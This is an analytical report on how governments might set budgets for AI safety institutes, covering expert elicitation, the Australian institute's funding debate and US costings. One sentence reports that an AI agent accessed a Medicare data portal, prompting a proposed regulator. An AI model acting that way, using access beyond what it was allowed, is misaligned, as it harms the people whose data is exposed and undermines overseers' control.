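# Using expert judgment to decide how much a government AI safety body should get

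## What experts can and cannot say about a budget

An AI safety body is a government unit that tests advanced AI systems, studies their risks and advises the state. Britain and the United States created theirs in 2023, Japan followed early in 2024, and several other governments now have one under various names. Their yearly budgets range from a few million dollars to roughly a hundred million, and there is no agreed method for choosing a figure. One option is to question experts in a structured way and treat their answers as data. Regulators of nuclear power, food and the environment have long done this when they lacked measurements and had to decide soon.

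The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the country's science and technology department, gives an idea of what the money buys. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading AI models before and after their release, briefs policymakers, does its own research on safeguards and gives outside researchers more than £15 million in grants. Staff are expensive because they could also work for the companies whose models they test. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. Testing also takes computing power, and work that touches on weapons or intelligence needs secure rooms and machines. A body without its own biologists or chemists has to hire them on contract or borrow them from another agency.

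The headline budget leaves out some of the resources a body has. The British institute has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, over twenty times its yearly funding. A body elsewhere would have to rent that computing or do without it. The headline figure can also change, and the institute is due to receive a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

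### Four questions inside one

Suppose a minister asks an AI researcher how much the national body needs, and the researcher answers £200 million. The researcher may want the body to do more than it does now, know that testing costs more than the minister believes, expect the work to greatly reduce the risk, or care more about the risk than the minister does. Two researchers who agree on every fact can still give different numbers. To set a budget, somebody has to decide which tasks the body should do, find out what each would cost, estimate how much the work would reduce risk, and decide how much that reduction is worth.

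A body's mandate, the list of tasks it is assigned, can greatly change its total budget. When IFP priced two versions of the American centre at the same rate per employee, the minimal version cost $26 million a year and the full version $84 million. Governments have chosen quite different mandates. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by a Brussels think tank, describes an EU office that enforces a law, alongside British and American institutes that did research and testing and relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, would add emergency risk assessments delivered directly to the President. Experts cannot show that one of these mandates is correct, or settle which body should hold a task. In the package that enlarged the British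 institute, HM Treasury also put £100 million into a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, so anyone who compares British spending with another country's has to decide whether to count it.

The cost of a task is a matter of fact, though often an uncertain one. Once a body has run a test, it can use its accounts to show that an earlier guess was wrong. People who have hired evaluators, rented computing and run tests have the relevant knowledge, but even their estimates span a wide range. IFP says that finding the most a model can do takes repeated experiments with the software around it, after which evaluators read through hundreds of pages of output to see whether a failure was real or came from a faulty question. Those hours are hard to forecast for a model that does not exist yet. IFP also expects a finished test to serve for many years before it needs major changes. That seems optimistic in a field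 that moves this fast, and an expert who expected to rebuild the tests every year would give a much higher figure.

The effect on risk is also a matter of fact, but it is much harder to find out. A given testing programme would presumably prevent some definite number of serious incidents over five years, but nobody will ever observe that number, because the country will go through those years either with the programme or without it. Health economists have dealt with a milder form of this problem. *Health Opportunity Costs* reports an exercise on how much health a sum of money buys in Britain's health service. Clinical experts gave judgments for their own disease areas, policy experts studied those judgments before giving theirs, and both groups stated how unsure they were.

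*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk of an attack into parts that an expert can think about: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Their product is the expected yearly damage. Murray and colleagues designed the method to compare attackers who have AI with attackers who do not. It could also inform a budget if a panel answered the same questions twice, once assuming that a government body tests models before release and once assuming that it does not. The difference in expected damage would be the body's effect. These answers would be shaky. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on the state of the art in this kind of modelling, and lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated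 estimates from experts among the obstacles. A budget based on the price of tasks is therefore better supported than one based on a claimed reduction in risk.

Suppose a panel did agree, and reported that £50 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack from 1.0% to 0.9%. The government would be paying £50 billion, on average, for each catastrophe averted. Whether that is a good price depends on what else the money could do, how the public weighs rare disasters against everyday needs, and how much risk the government is willing to accept. An AI researcher's opinion on this should count no more than anyone else's. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, a 2014 paper by the policy scholar Granger Morgan, makes a related distinction between topics on which some experts know enough to support a prediction and topics on which no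 such experts exist.

The boundary between fact and political choice is less clear than this suggests. Experts know which tasks are feasible, and a minister drawing up a mandate ought to hear from them. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* extends the method to qualitative matters, such as where to draw the limits of a problem, and recommends it to help set research priorities. An economist can work out what the government already pays to prevent a death on the roads and what the same rate would imply for AI. In each case, though, the expert's advice is conditional. Experts can say roughly what a task will cost if the state wants it done, or whether the work is worth paying for if the state values lives as it does in road safety. A panel can estimate the cost of several mandates and leave the choice among them to people whom voters can remove.

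### From opinions to tested judgments

An opinion survey can show what a profession thinks, but it counts the answers of many respondents equally and does not test their accuracy. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting probability judgments about defined quantities from selected experts. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan speaks of "carefully reasoned judgments" and warns against using the method as a cheap alternative to doing the science. The same warning holds for budgets, so a body that has invoices should read them before it convenes a panel.

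The figures in this example are invented, since no government seems to have published the cost of testing one model. The organisers ask an expert what it will cost to test one new leading model for its ability to assist cyberattacks, in 2027 prices and counting staff time, computing and contracts. She gives a 5th percentile of £200,000, a 50th of £600,000 and a 95th of £3 million. This means she thinks there is one chance in twenty that the cost will fall below £200,000, an even chance that it will exceed £600,000, and one chance in twenty that it will exceed £3 million. Her 90% range is £200,000 to £3 million.

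The long upper tail matters to whoever writes the budget. Ten tests at the middle figure come to £6 million. But a few tests may turn out very expensive, so the average cost lies above the middle one. A common shortcut estimates the average by weighting the three percentiles at 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185:

0.185 × £0.2m + 0.63 × £0.6m + 0.185 × £3m ≈ £0.97m

Ten tests would then cost about £9.7 million. If the expert had written only "£600,000", the body would on average have ended the year more than a third short.

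How much to trust her range depends on her calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Over many questions, 90% ranges should contain the truth about 90% of the time. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) used 80% ranges, which contain the truth for eight questions out of ten if the expert is perfectly calibrated. They also measured how narrow the ranges were, because anyone can score well with ranges too wide to miss.

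Organisers can check experts with seed questions, whose answers they already know or will soon learn, instead of waiting to see next year's testing costs. They might ask a budget panel what a comparable agency spent on outside contracts last year, if the accounts are complete but unpublished. The classical model is the best-known method built on such questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe its use in public health, in aviation, and in decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. A calibrated panel is a small group that has taken this kind of test before anyone combines its judgments.

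The Delphi method is an older technique, which *We're only in it for the knowledge* places among the first formal methods of elicitation. Experts answer anonymously in repeated rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. Hemming and colleagues ran a modified version by email, with written discussion between two rounds, on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef that could be checked against later measurements. One participant had put the density of a coral-eating starfish on a certain reef at 60 per survey tow, but noticed the mistake during the discussion and changed it to 0.6; divers later measured 0.14. Of the 58 second-round participants, 45 changed at least one estimate. The revisions tended to improve accuracy, and a group's pooled answer was almost always more accurate than those of individuals.

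But showing people numbers can bias their later estimates, an effect called anchoring. A panel that hears at the outset that Britain spends £66 million may well stay closer to that figure than it otherwise would. Hemming and colleagues limited the past data in their questionnaire for this reason. In politics, anchoring can be the goal, and IFP recommends that the President request its full figure because doing so "would anchor congressional negotiations".

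Selection bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from the people whose judgment was wanted. Of the 305 people invited to the reef study, 101 consented, 76 answered the first round and 58 answered the second. There is no way to know what the 229 who never answered would have said. The bias is probably a greater danger in a survey about an AI safety body's budget, because many of the people who know what testing costs work for organisations that might win the body's contracts, and those most alarmed by AI may be the most willing to reply.

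### What makes an estimate defensible

A figure is "defensible", in the sense used from here on, if it passes five tests.

The first condition is that the question has an answer. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* gives the minimum that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) expects: a quantity that somebody could in principle observe, with the place, period and units fixed in advance. "What would twenty tests of this kind cost in 2027?" meets this standard, but "What does the body need?" does not. Wording a question well is harder than it looks, and two of the reef questions proved ambiguous even after the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them.

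The organisers must also have chosen the experts by a stated rule. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* favours people who know the subject over people trained in statistics. A stated rule lets outsiders criticise the choice, but it does not guarantee good judges. Hemming and colleagues cite research from many fields in which experience, qualifications and reputation among peers did not predict who would judge well under uncertainty. When they asked participants to name experts, the participants named 85 men and 37 women.

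Third, the organisers should therefore have tested the experts' accuracy where possible. They can usually test estimates of costs, but mostly not estimates of effects on catastrophic risk, and good scores on cost questions would be weak evidence of good judgment about catastrophes.

Fourth, the result has to show any disagreement among the experts. If half a panel says £5 million and the other half says £50 million, the average is £27.5 million, which nobody on the panel believes. The two halves may have had different tests in mind, and the reason for the split is likely to be more useful to a finance ministry than the average.

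Last, another team could repeat the exercise. *Guidance on protocol development for EFSA generic scientific assessments* says the process should be "transparent, reviewable and repeatable". In practice, this means the organisers publish the questions, the rule for choosing experts, the individual answers and the arithmetic. A second team might well get a different number, but readers could then see why.

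These tests check how a figure was produced, so it can pass them all and still be wrong. For almost every choice of method it examined, *Reference Case Methods* found too little empirical evidence to support a recommendation.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a calibrated elicitation of an AI safety body's budget, though parts of one exist. Murray and colleagues asked experts structured questions and collected ranges, but their questions were about the damage from cyberattacks. IFP consulted people from testing organisations and produced a task-based costing, which prices the staff, computing and contracts that each assigned task requires. It gives single figures, whereas an elicitation would give ranges. Most public argument about these budgets has relied on simpler tools, namely opinion surveys and peer budgets (what comparable bodies in other countries receive).

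## The Australian AI Safety Institute: an opinion survey and comparisons with other countries

People arguing over Australia's AI Safety Institute cited both an opinion survey and the budgets of similar institutes in other countries. Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and for science, announced the institute on 25 November 2025. When a journalist at the press conference asked what its budget would be, Ayres deferred the figure to the mid-year budget update, due within weeks, and promised that the institute would be "funded to do its job properly" (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*).

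The update gave it A$29.8 million over four years, often reported in the press as A$29.9 million, or an average of about A$7.5 million a year. *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's article for the news agency AAP, puts only A$3.5 million in the first financial year, which was already five months old when Ayres made his announcement. This leaves about A$8.8 million a year for the next three years. From 2029–30 the institute is due to get A$7.9 million a year, a cut of about a tenth even before inflation.

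### The missing costing

Officials briefed their ministers on the institute in papers that were later released under freedom-of-information law. The main one, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), was finished the day before the announcement, and an update followed in February 2026. The update gives the A$29.8 million figure, but neither paper's readable text explains why that amount was chosen. Officials blacked out long passages, many under the exemptions for Cabinet material and internal deliberation, so a costing may well exist that the public cannot see. The plan attached to the November 2025 paper still listed "Confirm budget, resources, roles and responsibilities" as a task.

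The Australian AI Safety Institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources with four teams. The first tracks new AI capabilities, risks and harms, and the second tests advanced systems and does research on them. The third advises agencies and regulators and deals with outside experts and the intelligence services. The fourth handles requests from the rest of government and tracks how regulators respond to the risks they learn of. The institute has no statutory powers or enforcement role and does not advise the public directly. It can draw on expertise elsewhere in government. The department's *AI safety science* names two technical partners, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence agency) and CSIRO (its national science agency).

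The institute's first job advertisements offered research scientists and engineers between A$122,000 and A$173,000 a year. If each employee costs A$300,000 in all, including pension, equipment and office space, A$8.8 million pays for about 29 people across the four teams, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts. The same sum pays for about 17 people at the US$350,000 (roughly A$500,000) that the Institute for Progress allows for a technical employee in the American centre. Whether 17 or 29 people are enough depends largely on how many models the testing team has to examine each year and how thoroughly. A costing would start from that information, which the released text does not contain.

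### The Good Ancestors survey

In late 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian policy and research charity, polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) gives the main results. Asked what would attract them, or others like them, to a job at the institute, 67.9% of respondents chose the chance to make strong international connections. A majority (58.2%) wanted the institute to cover both catastrophic risks, such as losing control of an AI system, and broader problems, such as bias and loss of privacy, while 30.6% wanted it to work only on catastrophic risks and 11.2% only on the broader problems. An overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker for 90%, and more than half said that funding below A$10 million a year would stop them from taking a job at the institute.

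The last result is the closest thing to expert evidence in the Australian budget debate, and A$10 million is a third more than the institute's average funding. But the question was about whether respondents would work there. A researcher might turn down a job at an A$8 million institute because she expects ministers to ignore it, or because she wants more colleagues in her specialty, even if that budget would pay for all its tasks. Another might join an A$20 million institute that had far too little money for its mandate. Nobody asked the 139 respondents what a test costs or how many tests Australia should run, so their answers don't show what the work would cost.

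The A$10 million threshold may also have come from the questionnaire. Cyber Daily describes the deal-breaker as a lack of funding, defined as less than A$10 million a year, which reads like one item on a ready-made list. If so, a person whose minimum was A$10 million and a person whose minimum was A$60 million would both have ticked it. Someone who dislikes poorly funded agencies might have ticked it without thinking much about the figure, and a threshold of A$5 million or A$20 million might have drawn about as many ticks. The figure may also have anchored respondents' views of how much funding was enough.

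Good Ancestors could have tested for this by splitting the respondents at random and showing each group a different threshold. If 30% refused to work at an institute with less than A$5 million, 55% at one with less than A$10 million and 80% at one with less than A$20 million, the answers would show how the supply of willing staff grows with the budget. If about 55% refused at every threshold, the figure on the form would not have affected the answers. Groups of 35 to 45 people would reveal only large differences, but even rough estimates for several budgets would be more useful to a budget office than an estimate for one.

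Cyber Daily's article does not give the wording of the questions, the list of possible answers, how Good Ancestors found the 139 people or how many others it invited. Not all 139 can have answered the question about the institute's mission, because the article reports a share of 30.6%, and 42 people would make 30.2% and 43 would make 30.9%. The three published shares do fit 134 answers (78, 41 and 15), so a few respondents probably skipped the question. This makes little difference to the mission result, but for the funding question the article gives neither the number of answers nor an exact percentage, and "more than half" could mean 51% or 65%. The Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) also comes from a group with a cause, but it reports that the foundation questioned 2,010 members of the public, set quotas and calculated a margin of error. Only 9% of them had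 heard of the institute or of the government's National AI Plan, so surveying the general public could not have replaced surveying professionals.

Good Ancestors had taken a position on the budget before it ran the survey. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, had campaigned for an Australian institute since 2023, according to Saleem, who publicised an information session for people considering applying to the institute. In January 2025, its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) asked the Treasury for A$8–50 million a year. A charity's contacts tend to follow its work already, and many of them presumably share its view that the institute matters and deserves more money. The effect on the A$10 million result is hard to judge, but the result did not simply reproduce the charity's request. More than half of the people polled would have considered A$8 million, the bottom of the charity's range,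 too little.

To support its range, the submission also compared the institute's cost with the value of AI adoption to Australia, which it put at between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year by 2030. The institute would cost at most about 0.1% of that. This shows that Australia could afford the institute. To justify A$8 million or A$50 million, Good Ancestors would also have needed to estimate how much of the benefit would be lost without the institute, and how much more of it A$50 million would secure than A$8 million.

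The survey is more useful as evidence about recruitment. Good Ancestors helped to run sessions for applicants, so it was well placed to reach people who might apply. If a large share of the qualified people in Australia would turn the job down, the institute may not be able to fill its testing team, regardless of the costing. The answers also suggest that money is not the main obstacle, since far more respondents objected to bureaucracy than to a small budget. The department planned to hire through standard public service procedures and to buy its computer systems under the usual procurement rules. By contrast, the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* describes the British institute as built from the ground up, with flexible staffing and operations like a start-up's. If the survey is right, an extra A$2.5 million a year would lift the Australian institute over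 the threshold but still leave most of these candidates unhappy with the job.

Later events provide a weak check on the survey answers. The department had expected to begin in-house testing by 30 April 2026. Dundas Lawyers (2026) put the start of operations in June, and in July ministers said in a statement published by the Attorney-General's Department that the institute had begun testing frontier systems. It had also started research with CSIRO and finished a project with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on the risks of interactions between many AI agents. A budget below A$10 million therefore did not stop the institute from finding staff and opening, though it may still have lost the candidates it most wanted. The department could find out from its own records of applications, declined offers and unfilled posts, which would be better evidence than any survey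 of intentions.

### Britain as the benchmark

In Parliament, the argument was mostly about what other countries spend. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, called for a well-resourced and independent institute in her November 2025 *AI Policy Whitepaper*. In a 2026 opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, she asked for up to A$100 million a year. She wrote that the British institute receives 16 times more than the Australian one and that companies therefore give it early access to new models. Her example was Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities from the American company Anthropic, which the British institute had been able to test but Australia had not.

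Money probably helped Britain get that access, because it paid for people whom the companies take seriously. But the British institute also started two years earlier and has priority access to public computing. The blog hey.paris adds that Britain is home to Google DeepMind, whereas Australia imports its leading models. An Australian institute with A$100 million a year would still have to persuade foreign companies to give it access. Chaney also called the sum a rounding error in a federal budget of A$735 billion. It would be about 0.014% of that budget, but ministers turn down many programmes that are similarly small.

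At a Senate hearing in the first half of 2026, independent senator David Pocock asked Ayres why the institute would get so little compared with its peers in Britain and Canada. According to Dudley-Nicholson, Ayres replied that it had received "substantial investment", that it would grow stronger over time, and that it sat inside a government department, as the British and Canadian institutes do. The last point doesn't address Pocock's question about funding. Ayres could have answered that Australia had given its institute a smaller job than Britain's, and shown what that job costs. He had said at the November press conference that the institute would have "all the capabilities that it needs", but checking that claim requires a list of the institute's tasks and their costs.

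Press accounts give several different figures for British funding. Dudley-Nicholson gives A$120 million a year. The hey.paris blog compares Australia's A$29.9 million with Britain's initial investment of £100 million, which was not a yearly budget. ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, compares A$29.4 million over four years with about A$460 million for Britain. At A$1.90 to the pound, the £66 million a year cited earlier comes to about A$125 million, close to Dudley-Nicholson's figure. The A$460 million looks like a multi-year total, since it would cover a little under four years of funding at that yearly amount.

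Britain spends from 4 to 36 times as much as Australia, depending on which of these sums are compared. Comparing one year of British spending with Australia's four-year total gives a ratio of 4, and comparing the founding £100 million with the same total gives 6. Comparing one British year with Australia's short first year gives 36. The ratio between average years is about 17, so Chaney's "16 times" is a fair statement of the gap in cash. The further £120 million the British Treasury has announced will widen the gap, by an amount that depends on how many years the money has to last.

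The table below compares yearly funding in four countries. It uses round exchange rates (£1 = A$1.90, C$1 = A$1.05 and S$1 = A$1.10) and approximate figures for GDP and population in 2025. Dudley-Nicholson gives the Canadian budget as "$50 million" over five years, and these are Canadian dollars. Singapore's institute is part of Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, which the government founded in 2022 with S$50 million. The table spreads that money over five years. Some of it pays for research on other subjects, so the Singapore figures are probably too high. Australia has two rows because its first year was so short.

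| Country | Funding | Per year | Per million of GDP | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m a year | A$125m | £22 | A$1.80 |
| Singapore (whole centre) | S$50m over five years | A$11m | S$13 | A$1.80 |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | A$10.5m | C$3.10 | A$0.25 |
| Australia, average of all four years | A$29.9m over four years | A$7.5m | A$2.70 | A$0.27 |
| Australia, average from 2026–27 to 2028–29 | A$26.4m over three years | A$8.8m | A$3.10 | A$0.32 |

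Canada's position changes most with the measure used. Its announced total is nearly 1.8 times Australia's, but it covers an extra year, so the yearly ratio is 1.4. Relative to GDP, Canada spends the same as Australia does in the three fuller years, and per resident it spends less. Pocock's complaint that Australia lags behind Canada is therefore correct in cash terms but not per resident. Singapore spends less than a tenth of Britain's yearly sum but matches it per resident. Britain spends 17 times as much as Australia in cash terms and about 8 times as much relative to GDP.

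Which column to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. Spending relative to GDP, or per resident, shows how much effort a country is making and whether it contributes its share among allies. The cash column is a better guide to an institute's capacity for testing, because a thorough test of a new model needs about the same staff and computing in Canberra as in London. By that measure, the three smaller institutes all have far less money than Britain's. The cost of advising regulators, by contrast, probably grows with the number of agencies that want advice.

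People can therefore accurately cite other countries' budgets to support almost any figure in the Australian debate. If Australia matched Canada's spending as a share of GDP, it would spend about A$9 million a year, which is roughly what it has budgeted for the three fuller years. Matching Singapore's share would take about A$36 million, and matching Britain's about A$62 million. Matching Britain's spending in cash terms would take A$125 million. Chaney's A$100 million is less than Britain spends, but as a share of GDP it would be more than one and a half times Britain's spending.

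The comparison with other countries also assumes that they chose their budgets well and that their institutes do the same work. The Centre for Future Generations points out that some governments built new institutes while others added AI safety to existing bodies. An institute inside an existing body may use that body's offices, lawyers and computer systems, so its published budget can leave out costs that a new institute has to pay itself.

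Institutes can also share work, which weakens the case for copying another country's budget. In May 2026 the British AI Security Institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on good practice in testing and to share research findings. If the British results arrive quickly and in enough detail, Australia can run fewer tests of its own and spend the money on questions nobody else will study, such as how models behave in Australian public services. People who have worked in both institutes could estimate how much duplication the agreement avoids, which would help set the budget more than another comparison of total spending.

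The institute's place in government has also changed since ministers set its budget. On 15 July 2026 the government opened an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department's *Office of AI* says the office's job is to coordinate agencies, design a national AI standard and put that standard into law. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that in November the government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A regulator would need investigators and lawyers, and the institute's four teams include neither. If the institute became the regulator, its A$7.9 million a year would have to cover work that was not in its mandate when ministers set the budget.

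## The US centre for AI testing: pricing the tasks, and the pull of Britain's budget

The American debate has published costings that an outsider can check, which the Australian debate lacked. The government produced one for 2027, and two Washington think tanks have produced their own. The yearly figures range from $26 million to $155 million, mostly because the costings cover different tasks.

The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to national security risks and foreign AI. A month later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it a long list of tasks. As IFP points out, the plan uses "should" rather than "shall", so the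 list is not legally binding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

Sources disagree even on the centre's current budget. IFP puts it at about $15 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. That is $10 million from Congress plus half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the centre could spend over two years. ABC News reports $10 million a year, without the loan. NIST's own papers put the starting point for 2027 at $11 million.

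### What Congress has done

For fiscal 2026 Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, according to the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. In April 2026 the administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. A month later the House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million and told NIST to run a new grant programme on chip security out of the same sum. Because the loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, the House figure would leave the centre with about as much money as it already had, while the new grant programme would also have to come out of it.

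In June the House committee that oversees science agencies unanimously advanced a bill to put the centre into law. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though appropriators would still have to provide the money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, acknowledging that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, for much the same reason.

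The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bills on 12 November. Its summary of *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for the centre. The 2027 budget is not yet settled. A stopgap law, which in general holds agencies at the previous year's funding, expires on 11 December, as Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* explains. A House proposal, the *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would extend it to 19 March 2027. If it passes, the centre could spend almost half of the fiscal year on the previous year's budget.

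### The government's own costing

NIST's request for 2027 prices only the increase of $16 million. The existing $11 million appears as a single sum, with no breakdown.

The increase would pay for 34 new posts, and NIST lists the grade and salary of each. The posts include research scientists, people who design and run evaluations, two specialists in offensive cyber operations and three administrators. Their salaries come to $4.9 million in a full year. Because NIST expects to fill the posts gradually, it budgets for 25 person-years of work in the first year, with $3.7 million for salaries and $1.4 million for benefits. Pay and benefits take less than a third of the new money. Research contracts take $3 million, other outside services $2.1 million, communications and utilities $1.9 million and equipment $1.8 million.

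NIST also commits to publishing a set number of reports, which is rare in these debates. With the increase, the centre would publish 8 reports on leading AI models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. Without it, the centre would publish 4 in 2027 and 5 a year from 2029. The extra $16 million therefore works out at $4 million per additional report in the first year and about $2.3 million from 2029, if the extra funding continues. These figures are rough, since some of the money pays for research that would improve later tests. But a member of Congress can at least ask whether seven more reports a year are worth $16 million.

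The number of published reports is a weak measure of testing, though, because a quick look at a minor model counts as much as months of work on a dangerous one. ABC News found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, so it could score zero on this measure while testing models every week and reporting the results privately to officials.

The $27 million also reflects the administration's priorities. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing, shows that the same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. The centre is one of the few parts that would grow.

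### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP sorted the tasks in the Action Plan and Lutnick's announcement into four workstreams and estimated the staff each would need. It did this for two versions of the centre. The limited centre would cost $26 million a year and is the smallest that IFP thinks would still contribute meaningfully to the plan. The equipped centre, shown in the table, would cost $84 million a year and carry out every task. Dividing each sum by IFP's cost per post gives the approximate number of posts.

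| Workstream | Cost | Posts | What the limited centre would mostly lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 | Joint work with DARPA, the defence research agency, and hackathons |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 | Anything beyond basic tests and baseline standards |
| Monitor the field and run evaluations | $13.7m | 39 | Close work with intelligence agencies; a network for sharing threat reports |
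| Distribute findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2m | 29 | Standards for responding to incidents; help for companies guarding their models |
| Total | $52.0m | 148 | |

IFP bases the cost of each post on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices, equipment and other costs, which gives about $350,000. The multiplier comes from NIST's accounts, where internal operations cost 1.78 times salaries. IFP uses the same rate for everyone, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

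To the $52 million IFP adds support staff, at one for every six to ten technical staff. It adds 10% for other overheads, and then contracts and grants at 10% of the running total and computing at 8%. Applied to the published workstreams, these rules give:

Staff: $52.0m + $5.2m to $8.7m for support = $57.2m to $60.7m

With overheads: × 1.10 = $62.9m to $66.7m

With contracts and computing: × 1.18 = $74m to $79m

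That is $5–10 million short of $84 million. The difference may be the leadership and briefing posts, which IFP mentions but does not price separately in its text. The gap is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it shows the advantage of pricing each task, which lets readers find such gaps and ask about them.

Some of the assumptions probably make the total too high. The multiplier of 1.8 already includes NIST's internal running costs, so the further 10% for overheads may count some of them twice. Without that 10%, the total would be about $76 million. The 34 posts in NIST's request have an average salary of about $146,000, a quarter below IFP's figure, and at that rate the equipped centre would cost about $63 million. But people who could work for an AI company may not accept $146,000, and IFP expects some of them to be paid more than the normal maximum.

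The estimate for computing is the one most likely to be too low. IFP bases it on the size of the staff, which gives about $5.7 million. But the real cost depends on how many models the centre tests, how many attempts each test takes and how long the models run on each attempt, so two teams of the same size could have very different bills. The estimate for contracts may also be too low. Outside research, services and grants make up 37% of the increase that NIST requested, but less than 9% of IFP's total.

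The estimate also gives the cost of teams without specifying how much work they must do. IFP wants the centre to assess all models regularly, American and foreign, but its explanation does not give the number of tests this would require each year. Without that number, it is unclear whether 39 people to monitor the field and run evaluations would be more than enough or far too few.

IFP also compared its figures with staffing at similar bodies. It took the ratio of technical to support staff partly from the British institute and partly from METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. IFP does not name the experts it consulted, list the questions it put to them or say where they disagreed, so nobody else can judge how good their advice was.

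### A larger centre with its own secure computers

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo, written by a fellow in a part-time policy programme, recommends $67–155 million a year plus $155–275 million for setup. At IFP's rate, its proposed 80 to 150 technical staff would cost $28–53 million a year, less than half of the running costs at either end of the range. Most of the money would go on other things, so the disagreement with IFP is not really about the cost per person.

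The largest is probably a computing facility that could withstand attacks by foreign governments. Some tests require a copy of the model, and others use secret data, for example on nuclear weapons. FAS argues that no existing data centre is secure enough to hold such models once they become valuable to a hostile state. The facility could be small, with 128 to 512 advanced chips. Even at $40,000 each, 512 chips would cost only about $20 million, so the building and its security presumably account for most of the setup cost. Besides the emergency warnings to the President, FAS would have the centre fund basic research on controlling AI.

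IFP's total includes no setup cost. It expects the departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help develop tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it allows about $7 million for contracts and grants. Spreading the FAS setup cost over five years would bring the bill to $98–210 million a year. A centre could avoid much of the setup cost by borrowing secure machines from the national laboratories. FAS suggests this as a first step, though the laboratories would then bear a cost that isn't counted in the centre's budget.

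The FAS memo gives no probabilities for either of its two ranges. A budget office cannot use the upper end to decide how much to hold in reserve without knowing the chance that the recommended centre would cost more than $155 million.

### Replacing single figures with ranges

IFP's total follows from a short formula, and the formula makes it easy to see what happens when the inputs are uncertain. About 185 posts, including support staff, reproduce the published figure:

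185 posts × $0.35m × 1.10 for overheads × (1 + 0.10 for contracts + 0.08 for computing) ≈ $84m

Suppose a panel of experts gave 90% ranges for three of these inputs, with the tasks held fixed. The ranges below are invented, although the low figure for cost per post is roughly what NIST's planned salaries imply.

| Input | Single value | 90% range | Total if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
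| Posts | 185 | 130 to 260 | $59m to $118m |
| Cost per post | $350,000 | $260,000 to $470,000 | $62m to $113m |
| Computing, as a share of staff and overheads | 8% | 2% to 32% | $80m to $101m |

Setting all three inputs to their low ends gives $42 million, and setting them to their high ends gives $191 million. Both totals are very unlikely if the inputs vary independently. The usual way to find a likelier range is to have a computer draw a random value for each input, work out the total, and repeat this thousands of times. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 90% of the totals fall between $53 million and $136 million. The median is about $85 million and the average about $89 million.

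A government that set aside exactly $84 million would run short slightly more than half the time. To have a four in five chance of covering the tasks, it would need about $109 million, or a way to drop some tasks during the year. The estimate also makes the generous assumption that the number of staff and their seniority vary independently. If the tests prove harder than expected, the centre may need both more people and more senior people. If the two inputs are perfectly correlated, the 90% range widens to roughly $44–164 million.

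The number of posts affects the total most in this example, so a panel's time would be best spent on that. Computing has the widest range in relative terms but affects the total less, because its starting share is so small. A heavier programme of tests could easily change that.

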